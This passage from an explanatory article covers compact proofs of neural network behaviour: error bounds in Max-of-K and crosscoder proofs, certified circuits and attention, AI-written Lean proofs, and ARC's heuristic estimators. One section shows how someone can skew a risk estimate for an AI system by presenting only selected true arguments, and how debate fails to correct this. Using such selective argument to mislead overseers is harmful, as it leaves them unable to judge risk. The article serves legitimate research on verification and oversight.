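(The Frobenius norm is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries.)

The bounds get so much worse because each matrix multiplication compounds the overestimate. Each multiplication in this product sums 32 terms, so its worst case is about √32 ≈ 5.7 times its typical result. Multiplying four matrices takes three multiplications, which would make the ratio about 5.7³ ≈ 180 if all entries were the same size. With the repeated row-diff trick, the actual ratio is 97/1.85, or about 52.

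With an allowance of 97, C can prove that the maximum gets the most attention only if every smaller number is at least about 14 below it. Roughly 40% of lists meet that condition. The proof also has to allow for other errors, and it establishes an accuracy of at least 29.3% for this network. An otherwise similar proof that multiplies out part of the attention product establishes at least 63.5%.

Gross and colleagues write that combining the errors of the separate matrices in the worst way leads to a "trivial bound on performance". That is true of the Frobenius method, whose allowance of 2,732 is far larger than the entire difference in score between 0 and 63 (about 440). With that allowance, C could certify little more than the 64 lists in which all four numbers are the same. But the claim is too strong for the repeated row-diff trick, which gives a poor but not vacuous bound of 29.3%.

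### Multiplying out the matrices

Multiplying out the matrices avoids the problem because the positive and negative terms cancel during the calculation. C can then use the small result directly, without an explanation of why it is small, but the proof is longer. With a vocabulary of 50,000 and a width of 4,096, computing the full attention table would take about 10 trillion multiplications, although the embedding has only about 200 million weights.

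Filan asked what was wrong with doing this much computation, since it is tiny compared with running the network on every input. Gross agreed that it isn't that bad, even for large networks. A single modern graphics processor could do 10 trillion multiplications in seconds. So for purely linear steps, structureless noise mainly makes it harder to find the shortest possible proof, rather than a useful one.

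A single table can no longer describe the computation once it includes a nonlinear layer. Suppose one hidden unit carries an error of +0.01, another carries an error of −0.01, and the next layer adds their outputs. The errors would cancel on every input without a ReLU, but a ReLU passes on a unit's error only when that unit is active, so an error remains when only one of the two is active. Each combination of active and inactive units therefore needs its own table. Twenty units have about a million combinations, and the 512 neurons in the modular addition networks have 2⁵¹². A prover could consider only the combinations that occur, but finding them may require running the network on every input.

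The modular addition proofs used symmetry to avoid this for the main calculation, but not for the errors, which is why their bounds were so loose. In networks with many layers, each layer can also amplify the errors from the one before, and the whole-model bounds in *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* are vacuous. Gross and colleagues speculate that there is often no short, understandable reason why errors don't build up across layers. If so, better interpretability wouldn't solve the problem.

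### Proving that there is no pattern

ARC regards this as an instance of a general difficulty in mathematics, which is that a lack of structure is hard to prove. Its first example is the digits of π. If they behave like random digits, a tenth of them should be zeros, and the digits computed so far fit this well. But nobody has proved that the share stays near a tenth, because a proof would have to rule out every pattern that might eventually favour some digits over others. In 2024, ARC described such a proof as out of reach, along with proofs about the output of certain cryptographic hash functions and the way a gas spreads through a room.

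ARC also gives an example from an image-processing network. One neuron detects curves, and its connections to a neuron in a later layer suggest that it makes the later neuron detect curves too. Researchers would normally accept this explanation, but a proof would also have to show that no other neuron acts as an "anti-early curve detector" and cancels the signal. The number of such possible interactions grows quickly with network size, and the proof has to allow for all of them, including those unrelated to the behaviour being explained.

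In one respect, the problem is easier than the comparison with π suggests. A network with a finite set of inputs always has a brute-force proof, so the only question is how much shorter a proof can be. Proving that some kinds of structure are absent also takes fairly little computation. For example, a matrix's largest singular value limits how much the matrix can amplify any input, and in the Max-of-K network this gave a bound of 10.7 without an explanation of the noise.

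Worst-case reasoning is also useful when the leftover terms might not be noise. If each of the thousand terms at the start of this section takes its sign from a different part of the input, some input makes them all positive. Random testing would almost never find that input, but someone trying to make the network fail might. ARC's alternative is to presume that terms are unrelated until someone finds a connection, which gives a more realistic estimate but no guarantee against such an input.

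### Training the noise away

Gross's first remedy is to change the network. He told Filan in March 2025 that he was advising projects on whether fine-tuning, a further round of training, could suppress the noise enough to make proofs possible. The arithmetic is promising because reductions compound too. The repeated row-diff bound on the attention noise is a product of contributions from four leftovers, so halving each leftover would divide the bound by 16, from 97 to about 6, which is less than one step between neighbouring numbers. Suppressing the noise should also reduce accuracy very little, since the noise does nothing useful.

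These projects do not appear to have published results as of late 2026. In the closest test, Ladner and Althoff retrained GPT-2's sparse autoencoder at one layer and cut the proved limit on the autoencoder's error by about 90%. During training, their method computed a set containing every output that small changes to the input could cause, and penalised large sets. The retrained autoencoder used an average of about 14 features at a time, 81% fewer than before. A less computationally demanding version that made only low-rank changes to the weights also lowered the limit.

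This shows that training directly for a provable bound can greatly improve it. But Ladner and Althoff changed only the autoencoder, not GPT-2 itself. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* likewise trains crosscoders, not the underlying model, to reduce an error term. Neither study shows that a language model could keep its abilities if its noise were removed.

### Choosing directions systematically

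Fine-tuning can't remove noise that comes from parts of the network needed for other things. A network can represent more features than it has dimensions by giving each feature a direction almost perpendicular to the others. Random directions work well for this. In 1,024 dimensions, two random vectors of length 1 typically have an overlap (dot product) of about 1/32. Each active feature therefore adds a little noise to the others, and removing that noise would mean removing the feature.

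The obvious way to prove that a set of random directions has small overlaps is to check every pair. Gross's second remedy is to replace random directions with systematic ones, so that the bound follows from the construction. Computer scientists call this derandomisation. A textbook construction shows how it could work. The set starts with 1,024 vectors that each have a single 1 and zeros elsewhere. It also includes the 1,024 rows of a Hadamard matrix, which are mutually perpendicular and whose coordinates are all +1/32 or −1/32. Any two of the 2,048 vectors are either perpendicular or overlap by ±1/32. Checking all the pairs would take about 2 billion multiplications, but a prover who knows the construction only has to confirm that about 2 million coordinates follow the pattern.

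Even this wouldn't remove the original problem. If 20 other features are active at full strength, their overlaps with a given feature could add up to 20/32 ≈ 0.63, although the typical total is about 0.14. The construction would also have to limit how many overlaps can have the same sign at once. Gross described the idea as a direction for research, and nobody appears to have published a test of it on a trained network.

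He also told Filan that checking random directions faster than pair by pair would effectively require solving open problems in theoretical computer science. He didn't name them, but one relevant question is how fast computers can multiply matrices, because a table of all the overlaps between directions is a matrix product. The usual method takes about n³ steps to multiply two n-by-n matrices.

Computing the overlaps among 50,000 directions in 50,000 dimensions takes about 125 trillion steps. Multiplication methods that need far fewer steps in theory tend to have constant factors so large that ordinary software doesn't use them, so they probably don't change what anyone can prove about a real network. A faster check might still exist, since a prover needs only a bound on the overlaps, not their exact values. Faster multiplication wouldn't help with ReLUs, because the difficulty there is the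 number of different tables.

### Sampling the noise or rebuilding the network

Filan suggested keeping the network as it is and sampling the noise. C would calculate a few random entries of the leftover product and use them to estimate how large the rest are. Gross called this "a great approach" and said he was looking for someone to work on it with him. He pointed out that different paths through a network share some matrices, so someone would have to work out how to combine the samples. A sample could also miss a rare large entry, so the result would hold only with high probability.

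Gross's most drastic proposal is to replace the network with a program that is easier to prove things about. Where the stakes justify the effort, he would first simplify the network by fine-tuning and work out how it performs its task. An AI system would then write the new program from scratch, using the same principles. The proof would apply only to the new program, so its developers would still have to show that it performs the task as well as the original network.

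## Attempts to automate and scale the proofs

Researchers wrote the proofs for Max-of-K, modular addition and S₅ by hand after studying small networks, each trained on one task. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features*, from June 2026, identifies this manual work as the main bottleneck to scaling compact proofs. Gross and his co-authors outline a general procedure that starts from a crosscoder. Researchers could train a crosscoder on a new network and apply the procedure without first working out the network's algorithm.

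### From a crosscoder to a proof

A crosscoder converts a network's activations at many layers into a single list of feature strengths, most of which are zero, and then reconstructs the activations at each layer from that list. The crosscoder in the main experiment covers 17 points in the network and has 1,536 features, about 20 of which are active on a typical token.

Gross explained to Filan how these lists could replace most of the computation in a brute-force proof. The proof contains a list for every input, from which the checker reconstructs the last layer's activations and reads off a prediction, skipping the layers in between. The checker also reconstructs the first layer's activations, measures how far they are from the real ones, and bounds how much that difference could grow by the last layer. Poor lists loosen the bound but don't make it invalid.

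Making the lists takes at least as much computation as brute force, because it requires running the network on every input. That computation counts as part of finding the proof rather than checking it.

### How errors multiply across layers

Let εₙ be the distance between the network's real activations at layer n and the crosscoder's reconstruction of them. The proof bounds this error one layer at a time:

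εₙ ≤ Kₙ × εₙ₋₁ + tₙ

Kₙ is the layer's Lipschitz constant, the largest factor by which the layer can stretch the distance between two inputs. The transition error tₙ is the new error that arises at this layer. To find it, one would run the layer on the previous layer's reconstruction and measure how far the output is from the crosscoder's reconstruction of this layer.

The bound can grow very quickly. If each of 12 layers has a Lipschitz constant of 2, the bound is 2¹² = 4,096 times the initial error. The table shows the bound after different numbers of layers, starting from an error of 0.01.

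| Layers | K = 2, no transition errors | K = 2, transition errors of 0.01 | K = 1.1, transition errors of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| 4 | 0.16 | 0.31 | 0.06 |
| 8 | 2.56 | 5.11 | 0.14 |
| 12 | 40.96 | 81.91 | 0.25 |

A better crosscoder would only partly solve this problem. Halving every error in the third column would halve the final bound, to about 41, while reducing the Lipschitz constant from 2 to 1.1 would cut it to 0.25. The real error may also be far smaller than the bound, because the Lipschitz constant measures how much a layer stretches the direction it stretches most, and the crosscoder's errors may point in other directions. The proof has to assume the worst case at every layer, as it does with structureless noise.

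### When features act together

Running each layer on every reconstruction would give the transition errors exactly but take as much computation as brute force. Gross and his co-authors therefore approximate each layer by a sum of functions that each depend on the strength of one feature. A checker can tabulate such a function once and look up its value for every input. The approximation is exact only if the features don't affect one another, so the proof needs a bound on their interactions.

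In an MLP layer, features interact at individual neurons. Suppose one feature adds 3 to a ReLU neuron's input and another subtracts 1. The neuron outputs 2, but a prover who considers only the first feature would predict 3. This error of 1 is no larger than the ignored contribution, and it never can be, because a ReLU's output never changes by more than its input does. The prover can therefore consider only the feature with the largest contribution at each neuron and use the sum of the sizes of the other contributions as an error bound. If 19 other features each contribute 0.2 or −0.2, the bound is 3.8, which is more than the largest feature's contribution of 3. If their signs are unrelated, the size of their total is typically about 0.9.

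The interaction metric measures how much each ignored feature adds to this allowance. For a given token and neuron, with dominant feature i and another feature j, it is

I(i, j) = (‖w‖ / N) × |contribution of j to the neuron's input|

where ‖w‖ is the size of the neuron's output weights and N is a typical size for the residual stream at that layer. A feature therefore scores high if it contributes a lot to a neuron that has a large effect on the rest of the network.

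Filan asked why the proof considers only pairs of features, when three or more might interact unexpectedly. Gross replied that the prover can choose any group size, and larger groups give tighter bounds but longer proofs. Pairs are the smallest groups that let the prover identify the strongest feature at a neuron. He estimated that checking all the pairs takes about as much computation as running the network once per pair, or roughly 2.4 million runs for 1,536 features (counting each pair in both orders). That number doesn't depend on the size of the dataset.

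The experiments don't quite match this plan, because the dominant feature is chosen separately for each token. Gross and his co-authors expect that a compact proof could allow for this, since the same features tend to dominate in similar cases, but they haven't shown how.

### Training for one feature per neuron

The researchers tested the metric on TinyStories-Instruct-33M, a small language model that writes simple English stories. With an ordinary crosscoder, the dominant feature accounted for about 30% of the total size of the contributions to a neuron. They then changed the crosscoder's training to penalize all the other contributions. This raised the dominant feature's share to 60% with almost no increase in reconstruction error. A stronger penalty raised the share to 92% but increased the error by 25%.

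They also tested the model with only the dominant feature kept at each neuron. They scored it by comparing its loss with its normal loss and with its loss after removing all the layer's features. For example, if the loss is normally 2, rises to 6 without any of the features, and is 3 with some of them, those features recover 75% of the lost performance. In the second layer, the dominant features alone kept 63% of the performance that the full reconstruction recovered, compared with 10% for a crosscoder trained without the penalty.

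This is a large improvement, and it didn't make the features noticeably harder for another language model to describe. But the 63% is an average over 10,000 tokens, not a proved bound, and the feature kept can differ for every neuron and every token. The full reconstruction was itself poor in later layers. It recovered over 90% of performance in the first layer but only 13% in the last. A penalty five times stronger also halved the share recovered in the second layer.

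The penalty worked less well on a transformer trained on modular addition, where each neuron needs both a sine and a cosine component. The reconstruction broke down once the dominant feature's share rose above about 60%. One feature per neuron is therefore too simple a description even for some networks whose algorithm people understand well.

### No useful bound for a whole model

The crosscoder procedure has not produced a useful bound for any complete language model, because the error terms are large enough to make the whole-model bound vacuous. Only the bounds for single MLP layers are non-vacuous. They limit how wrong the crosscoder's account of one layer can be, but they do not limit how often the model gives wrong answers.

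The proof is also incomplete. Gross and his co-authors worked out the interaction error only for MLP layers. They made some progress on attention scores, which they split into parts that depend on average activations and parts that depend on the features active in a particular text. Few pairs of features interacted strongly, so a proof might be able to handle most pairs with little computation. They haven't yet bounded the effect of what the attention heads copy, or dealt with layer normalisation, though they could avoid the latter by training networks without it.

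The researchers suggest allowing several dominant features per neuron or grouping similar tokens, and they expect a tighter bound to require a longer proof. Accounting exactly for 20 active features would mean considering about a million combinations at each neuron. The procedure automates much of the proof writing, but it doesn't yet produce an explanation good enough to make the proof useful.

### Certified circuits for small image networks

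Other researchers obtained guarantees about explanations in 2026 by proving narrower claims. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, February 2026) presented an automated search for circuits that provably match the full network on all images close to a given set. The method feeds each image into two copies of the network, one complete and one with everything outside the circuit set to zero. A standard verification tool then tries to prove that the two outputs never differ by more than a chosen tolerance. The search starts with the whole network and tries removing one component at a time, keeping a removal only if the tool can still prove the claim.

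They compared this with an ordinary search that tests each removal on sample images. All the certified circuits match the network throughout the region, because the search accepts no others. Most of the ordinary circuits do not:

| Images | Ordinary circuits that match throughout the region | Components, ordinary / certified | Time for certified search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 19% | 12.6 / 15.8 | 10 minutes |
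| Everyday objects (CIFAR-10) | 47% | 16.5 / 19.2 | 50 minutes |
| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 28% | 28.9 / 29.6 | 17 minutes |
| Aircraft taxiing (TaxiNet) | 10% | 5.8 / 6.8 | 3 minutes |

The certified circuits are only slightly larger, so the ordinary searches usually missed just a few components. However, the ordinary searches took less than a second.

Hadad and colleagues also certify that a circuit stays close to the network's output on the given images when the omitted components take any values that nearby images could produce. This resembles pessimal ablation but excludes combinations of values that no nearby image produces. Circuits found by the usual method of replacing omitted components with zeros or averages passed this stricter test between 33% and 63% of the time.

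The networks are small image classifiers of the kind used in verification competitions, and the guarantees cover only small regions around chosen images. The verification tool also has to analyse the whole network in every query, so finding a good circuit doesn't reduce the computation needed for verification, whereas the explanation in a compact proof does.

### Certified attention around a single input

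In September 2026, *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues) reached larger networks by certifying how attention heads behave near one text at a time. The method can certify that a head keeps attending most to the same token, that chosen tokens together receive at least a given share of its attention, or that the spread of its attention stays within set limits.

They get tighter results by using the fact that attention shares must add up to 100%. Suppose a head gives token A between 45% and 70% of its attention, B between 25% and 50%, and C between 20% and 40%. Considered separately, these ranges allow B to get 50% and A only 45%. But A and C together always get at least 65%, so B can get at most 35%. A therefore always gets more attention than B.

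The team applied the method to two heads in the first layer of GPT-2 small, which has 124 million parameters. Earlier researchers had identified both as heads that attend to a repeated name. In tests on 60 sentences, one head did this in all 60 and the other in 36. When the team allowed every number in the token vectors to change by up to 0.0005, they could certify that the first head's main target stayed the same for all 60 sentences, but could do so for the second head on only one. This contrast suggests that the second head's behaviour is much less stable, although failing to certify a target doesn't prove that the attention changes.

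The regions are so small that the certificate doesn't cover even a single changed word. Changes of even 0.001 to 0.002 are only 3–7% of what it would take to turn a token into the nearest other token. For the much smaller model BERT-tiny, Zhang and colleagues also tried larger regions that span five paraphrases of a sentence.

The method becomes looser and slower in larger models. In the second layer of GPT-2 medium, which has 355 million parameters, it certified the main target of attention in 41% of cases and took about 45 minutes per sample. Attacks failed to change the target in 91% of cases, so many of the uncertified heads may well be stable. Beyond the first layer, the certificates are not strict proofs, because they rely on a sampled estimate of one error term, multiplied by a safety factor. A search for counterexamples in 450 test settings found none.

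### What the "Misery" paper proves

Ladner and Althoff, whose September 2026 paper showed how easily synonyms change the active features of sparse autoencoders and transcoders, come closer to what a crosscoder proof needs. They bound the difference between one layer of a language model and its sparse replacement. They run the model on several paraphrases of a sentence, record the activations at that layer, and take the smallest box that contains them all. They prove that for every input in the box, the two outputs differ by at most δ in each coordinate. The verification tool finds a valid δ, and Lean, a proof assistant, has checked the steps they added to the tool's standard method.

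They obtained such limits for every layer of GPT-2 and for larger models, including Llama 3.2 1B, whose sparse autoencoder has 131,072 features. At layer 1 of that model, the median limit for single-synonym changes was 0.23, about four times the largest difference that attacks found. For complete rephrasings it was 1.9, about ten times the largest difference found. For almost every feature, the tool could no longer determine whether it would stay active or inactive.

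These results are not a proof about a whole model. Each box comes from activations that Ladner and Althoff observed, so a new paraphrase might produce activations outside it. They propose verifying the model block by block, by proving that all activations in one block's box lead to activations inside the next block's box. But for GPT-2's layer 6, the boxes are about five times too small, and larger boxes give much looser limits. When they allowed every activation at that layer to vary by 0.1 instead of 0.01, the median limit for the original autoencoder rose from 11 to 320.

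The paper is indirectly relevant because a crosscoder proof also depends on how closely a sparse dictionary matches each layer. The loose limits suggest that current dictionaries would introduce large errors at many layers, which the recursion would then multiply. The paper never mentions compact proofs or compares the length of a proof with brute force, so it isn't evidence that short proofs are impossible.

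### AI systems that write machine-checked proofs

AI systems can now do much of the work of finding and formalising proofs. *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026) reports that Gauss, a system from the company Math, Inc., wrote about 200,000 lines of Lean to verify Fields Medal-winning proofs about sphere packing. AI agents found the proofs for the mathematics paper *Copying along Arithmetic Progressions Cannot Simulate Interleaving with Polylogarithmic Loss* (2026) and wrote them in Lean. The human author chose the questions and checked the main definitions.

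In *Formally Verified Autoresearch for Analyzing the Expressivity of Multi-Head Attention* (2026), Viswanathan, Dimitrov and colleagues applied such a system to the theory behind interpretability. They asked how many attention heads a one-layer attention-only transformer needs to compute a given yes-or-no function of n bits. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol ran for about 9.5 hours without further human input and derived the main theorems, which Lean later checked. One head is enough only if the answer depends on whether a weighted sum of the bits exceeds a threshold. Determining whether the number of ones is odd takes n heads. Unlike a compact proof, which is about one trained network, these theorems are about what a type of network can compute.

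An AI system could write both parts of a compact proof, the program C and the argument Q, and Lean could then check Q. *TorchLean* (George, Cruden and colleagues, 2026) provides a framework for defining, running and verifying neural networks inside Lean, which could help proofs account for rounding, something the first compact proofs left out. People would still have to check that the formal theorem describes the network and the inputs they care about.

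All of this makes proofs easier to find, but it doesn't change whether a given network has a short proof with a good bound. If the network's structureless noise has no bound that is both tight and quick to compute, no AI system can find one without changing the network.

However, better search would make a failure to find a short proof stronger evidence that none exists. A few researchers may miss such a proof, but a strong AI system would be less likely to miss it after a long search. The OV circuit in the Max-of-K networks would be a natural test, because Gross and colleagues found no computationally efficient way to verify it. As of late 2026, no AI-written proof for this circuit appears to have been published.

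## What a heuristic explanation is

A heuristic explanation, or heuristic argument, estimates a quantity from its definition, treating its parts as unrelated unless someone has pointed out a connection. The estimate is a best guess that may change with later findings.

### The presumption of independence

Suppose X and Y are two uncertain quantities whose averages are known. The average of their product is

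E[XY] = E[X]E[Y] + Cov(X, Y)

where the covariance, Cov(X, Y), measures how much the two rise and fall together. If nobody knows how X and Y are related, there is no more reason to guess a positive covariance than a negative one. The default is therefore to set it to zero and use E[X]E[Y] as the estimate. Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022), in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, call this rule the presumption of independence.

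For example, suppose one neuron is active on 50% of inputs and another on 20%. The default estimate is that both are active on 10% of inputs. If someone then shows that the second neuron is active only when the first is, the estimate rises to 20%. A prover who knew just the two percentages could conclude only that the answer lies between 0% and 20%.

Mathematicians have long reasoned by this rule, and Terence Tao set out nearly the same principle in a 2012 blog post. Christiano and his co-authors wanted to know whether the rule could become part of a formal system, as the rules of proof have.

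### Counting twin primes

Twin primes are pairs of primes that differ by 2, such as 11 and 13. The chance that a number near x is prime is about 1/ln x, where ln is the natural logarithm. If "x is prime" and "x + 2 is prime" were independent, the chance of both would be about 1/(ln x)². Adding this up for every x below a million gives an estimate of about 6,250 pairs.

However, the two events are related. If x is a prime above 2, it is odd, so x + 2 is also odd and twice as likely to be prime as a random number. Divisibility by 3 lowers the estimate. Two independent numbers would both not be divisible by 3 with probability ⅔ × ⅔ = 4/9, but x and x + 2 are both not divisible by 3 only when x leaves a remainder of 2 after division by 3, which has probability 1/3. This multiplies the estimate by (1/3)/(4/9) = ¾. Each larger prime gives a smaller correction of the same kind.

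| Fact added to the argument | Effect | Estimated pairs below 1 million |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 6,250 |
| x and x + 2 are both odd or both even | × 2 | 12,490 |
| Multiples of 3 | × 3/4 | 9,370 |
| Multiples of 5 | × 15/16 | 8,780 |
| Multiples of 7 | × 35/36 | 8,540 |
| Multiples of all larger primes | × 0.97 | 8,250 |

The actual number is 8,169, so the final estimate is about 1% too high. The estimate is much easier to get than a proof because it doesn't require proving that there are no further connections.

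Christiano and colleagues write that such an estimate can be wrong by chance, as when the corrected argument predicts between one and two pairs from 10,000 to 10,100 and there are four. It can also be wrong because the argument missed a connection. The same starting point predicts about 6,250 pairs of primes that differ by 1, but there is only one, 2 and 3, because one of any two neighbouring numbers is even. The probabilities in a heuristic argument account for chance but not for missed connections, so even an estimate of 100% may be wrong.

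Some connections are much harder to notice. The equation a³ + b³ = c³ has no solutions in positive whole numbers, but a simple heuristic argument predicts about three with a and b up to a million, and gives a 100% probability that at least one solution exists. The argument fails because any large solution would have to come from a smaller one through a complicated formula, so if there are no small solutions, there are none. The reliability of a heuristic estimate therefore depends on how thoroughly we have searched for such connections.

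### A product of noisy matrices

The same rule gives an estimate for the structureless noise that weakens compact proofs. If A and B are 32-by-32 matrices whose entries are +0.1 or −0.1 in no apparent pattern, each entry of AB is a sum of 32 terms, each +0.01 or −0.01. Under the presumption of independence, every term has expected value zero, so the best guess for the entry is also zero.

To estimate how far the entry is likely to be from zero, one can square the sum. This gives 32 squared terms of 0.0001 each and 992 products of two different terms. If those products average zero, which is the default assumption, the expected square is 0.0032 and the typical size is √0.0032 ≈ 0.057. A worst-case bound must allow for all 32 terms having the same sign, which would give 0.32.

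The difference grows with each further matrix:

| Matrices multiplied | Terms in each entry | Typical size | Worst case | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 32 | 0.057 | 0.32 | 5.7 |
| 3 | 1,024 | 0.032 | 1.02 | 32 |
| 4 | 32,768 | 0.018 | 3.28 | 181 |

Now suppose someone points out that B is A with its rows and columns swapped. Each diagonal entry of AB is then the dot product of a row of A with itself, so all 32 terms are +0.01 and the entry is 0.32. The estimate for those 32 entries rises from zero to the worst case, while the other 992 estimates stay at zero. Such a connection is plausible, since the attention scores of a Max-of-K network also use the same token embedding twice, once for the query and once for the token it attends to.

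In the Max-of-K networks, a short proof likewise had to allow for more attention noise than there actually was. Slides on compact proofs from the Topos Institute (2024) list heuristic arguments, along with fine-tuning and sampling, as possible ways to deal with such noise.

### Proofs, samples and hunches

Later findings can overturn a heuristic argument, but not a valid proof. A heuristic argument can otherwise resemble a proof, since every step except the presumption of independence may be strictly deductive.

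Random sampling also gives an uncertain estimate, but it does so by generalizing from the terms checked to the rest. Suppose a sum has a million terms that seem equally likely to be positive or negative, so the default estimate is zero. Someone calculates 1,000 terms chosen at random, and each is 7. A person using sampling infers that the other terms are probably similar and estimates a total of about 7 million. A deductive estimate rises only to 7,000, because the other 999,000 terms keep their default estimate of zero.

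The sampler's estimate is almost certainly closer to the truth here. But sampling doesn't show why the terms are 7, and it would give the same result for a program too scrambled for anyone to understand. Deducing 7 million would require finding the reason in the definition of the terms. Christiano and colleagues want estimates of this second kind because they hope to learn why a network behaves as it does. Later work from the Alignment Research Center, such as *AlgZoo*, calls them mechanistic estimates.

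The distinction has no formal definition yet. Randomness alone doesn't account for it, because testing a program on a fixed list of random-looking inputs would reveal just as little about how the program works. Christiano and his co-authors propose a general definition of a heuristic estimator, but it also allows sampling, so they have to exclude sampling informally.

An informal hunch may not follow from the definition of the problem. For example, a mathematician might doubt a theorem because it contains the constant 3.14158, which looks like a mistake for π. A heuristic argument instead sets out a calculation that others can repeat, and the aim is to make it precise enough for a machine to check. Christiano et al. contrast heuristic arguments with interpretability, whose explanations are also open to revision but are meant for human readers.

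### An estimator and its arguments

Ordinary heuristic arguments still depend on judgement about which connections matter and how to combine them. To remove that judgement, Christiano and his co-authors proposed the heuristic estimator, modelled on a proof verifier. A verifier is a program that takes a statement and a supposed proof and checks whether the proof is valid. A heuristic estimator takes a mathematical expression Y and a set of arguments Π, and returns a number, G(Y; Π). Given no arguments, it returns a default estimate. It doesn't look for arguments itself. The Alignment Research Center's *Research update* compares this to the way a verifier checks proofs without looking for them.

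The estimator takes a set of arguments because one argument is rarely conclusive. If one person finds a reason to raise an estimate and another finds a reason to lower it, the estimator has to combine the two reasons.

Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators*, illustrate this by estimating the sum of the sixth decimal digits of √101 through √120. With no calculation, the estimate for each digit is 4.5, the average of 0 through 9, so the estimate for the sum is 20 × 4.5 = 90. A proof that the first digit is 5 raises it to 90.5, and a proof that the second is 4 lowers it back to 90. After all 20 proofs, the estimate is the exact answer, 78.

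The 2022 paper asks a good estimator to have six properties:

| Property | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Constants | The estimate of a plain number is that number. |
| Linearity | G(aX + bY; Π) = a × G(X; Π) + b × G(Y; Π) |
| Respect for proofs | A proof that X ≥ 0 can serve as an argument that keeps the estimate of X at or above 0, whatever other arguments there are. |
| Irrelevant arguments | An argument with no bearing on X leaves the estimate of X unchanged. |
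| Repetition and order | Repeating or reordering the arguments changes nothing. |
| Presumption of independence | G(XY; Π) = G(X; Π) × G(Y; Π) if no argument in Π connects X and Y. |

The rules for irrelevant arguments and for independence are informal, because nobody has defined exactly when an argument is irrelevant or connects two quantities.

Even plausible estimators can fail simple tests. For example, an estimator might accept only proofs of upper and lower bounds and return the midpoint between the best upper bound and the best lower bound. Suppose A and B are each 0 or 1, and nothing else about them is provable. The products AB, A(1 − B), (1 − A)B and (1 − A)(1 − B) are then also 0 or 1, so the estimator returns ½ for each, and the four estimates add up to 2. But exactly one of the four products must be 1, so their sum is 1, and the estimator violates linearity.

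Christiano and his co-authors knew of no estimator with all six properties, and having all six would not guarantee that an estimator was sensible. The 2024 paper describes an algorithm from Eric Neyman's doctoral thesis that, for circuits of logic gates, satisfies linearity and respect for proofs. However, uninformative arguments change its estimates.

### Recording dependence with cumulants

The presumption of independence is simple for two quantities with no known connection. With three or more, someone may know how some of them are related but not others. Christiano and his co-authors handle this with joint cumulants, numbers that each record one part of the dependence among a group of quantities. The cumulant of a single quantity is its average, and that of a pair is its covariance. For three quantities, the cumulant κ(X, Y, Z) is whatever remains of the average product once the averages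 and covariances have been taken into account:

E[XYZ] = E[X]E[Y]E[Z] + Cov(X, Y)E[Z] + Cov(X, Z)E[Y] + Cov(Y, Z)E[X] + κ(X, Y, Z)

Larger groups follow the same pattern, with one term for each way of dividing the group into smaller ones.

A three-way cumulant can reveal a connection that no pair shows. Let X and Y be coin flips that each count as +1 or −1, and let Z be their product. Each of the three averages zero, and any two are independent, so every covariance is zero. But XYZ = XY × XY, which is always 1, so the three-way cumulant is 1.

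The generalised default is to set every cumulant to zero unless an argument gives its value. In the coin example, the estimate of E[XYZ] starts at 0 and rises to 1 when someone points out that Z is the product of the other two. An algorithm called cumulant propagation carries these cumulant estimates through a calculation step by step.

This default conflicts with respect for proofs. Suppose X, Y and Z average zero and have a variance of 1, the covariance of X with Y is 0.9, and so is that of Y with Z. Nobody has calculated the covariance of X with Z, so the default sets it to zero. The estimate for the average of (X − 2Y + Z)² is then

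1 + 4 + 1 − 4 × 0.9 − 4 × 0.9 + 2 × 0 = −1.2

But a square can't be negative. Replacing the result with zero would discard the information in the other five terms, and a simple version of that fix would also break linearity. It's better in this case to guess that X and Z are related only through Y, which gives a covariance of 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 and an estimate of 0.42. Christiano and his co-authors didn't know how to extend this solution to larger groups without an enormous increase in computation.

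### True arguments that mislead

A true heuristic argument can move an estimate away from the truth, whereas a proof can only narrow the range of possible answers, whatever the motive of the person supplying it. In the twin prime calculation, the fact about odd and even numbers raised the estimate from 6,250 to 12,490, which is further from the actual figure of 8,169. Later corrections reversed most of that increase, but someone who wanted a high number could have stopped before making them.

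Suppose 10,000 terms, each +1 or −1, add up to zero. Someone can raise the estimate of the sum to 1,000 by presenting only 1,000 positive terms, each with a valid proof of its value. If the sum described the risk from an AI system, a company could make the risk look low by presenting only the calculations that reduced it.

Letting an opponent respond doesn't solve the problem. Suppose each term is 2 with probability ⅓ and −1 with probability ⅔, so the expected total is zero. Two debaters take turns revealing terms. One reveals 2s to raise the estimate and the other reveals −1s to lower it, so after each has revealed 100 terms, the estimate is 100. The debater arguing for a high total wins whether or not the total is high, because each 2 moves the estimate more than each −1.

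Christiano and colleagues construct infinite sums for which selected arguments can push the estimate up or down forever, even when the quantity has provable upper and lower limits. They conclude that a reliable estimate based on arguments from an untrusted source must also account for how the source chose them, which their estimator cannot do. They suspect that the worst cases arise only for unusually badly behaved quantities. They write that the problem would call the entire project into question if it turned out to be general.

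### Errors that nobody can predict

The 2024 paper looked for a further property that a good estimator must have. Its principle is that an estimator shouldn't be able to predict its own errors. If it could predict that its estimate was too low, it should already have raised the estimate.

In probability theory, the law of iterated expectations expresses a similar idea. A person's best guess of what they will believe after learning more must equal what they believe now. The corresponding property for an estimator is called iterated estimation:

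G(G(Y; Π); Π′) = G(Y; Π′), where Π′ contains some or all of the arguments in Π

In the square root example, the estimate after the proof of the first digit is 90.5. Given only that proof, the estimator's estimate of its own output after the second proof must also be 90.5, even though that output will be 90.

A related property, error orthogonality, rules out errors that are predictable from the estimator's other estimates. For example, if the estimate of Y tended to be too low when the estimate of X was high, the estimator should have used the estimate of X to improve the estimate of Y.

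Both properties are hard to use because they concern the estimator's estimates of itself. A program could satisfy iterated estimation by recognising expressions that contain its own estimates and returning the required number, without being any better at estimating other things. They also give little guidance on what an estimator should return for a simple expression, because even the simplest case they cover includes the estimator's own code.

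Christiano and colleagues therefore tried to replace self-estimates with averages over a range of problems. They call an estimate f(Y) accurate with respect to a predictor X if

E[(Y − f(Y)) × X] = 0

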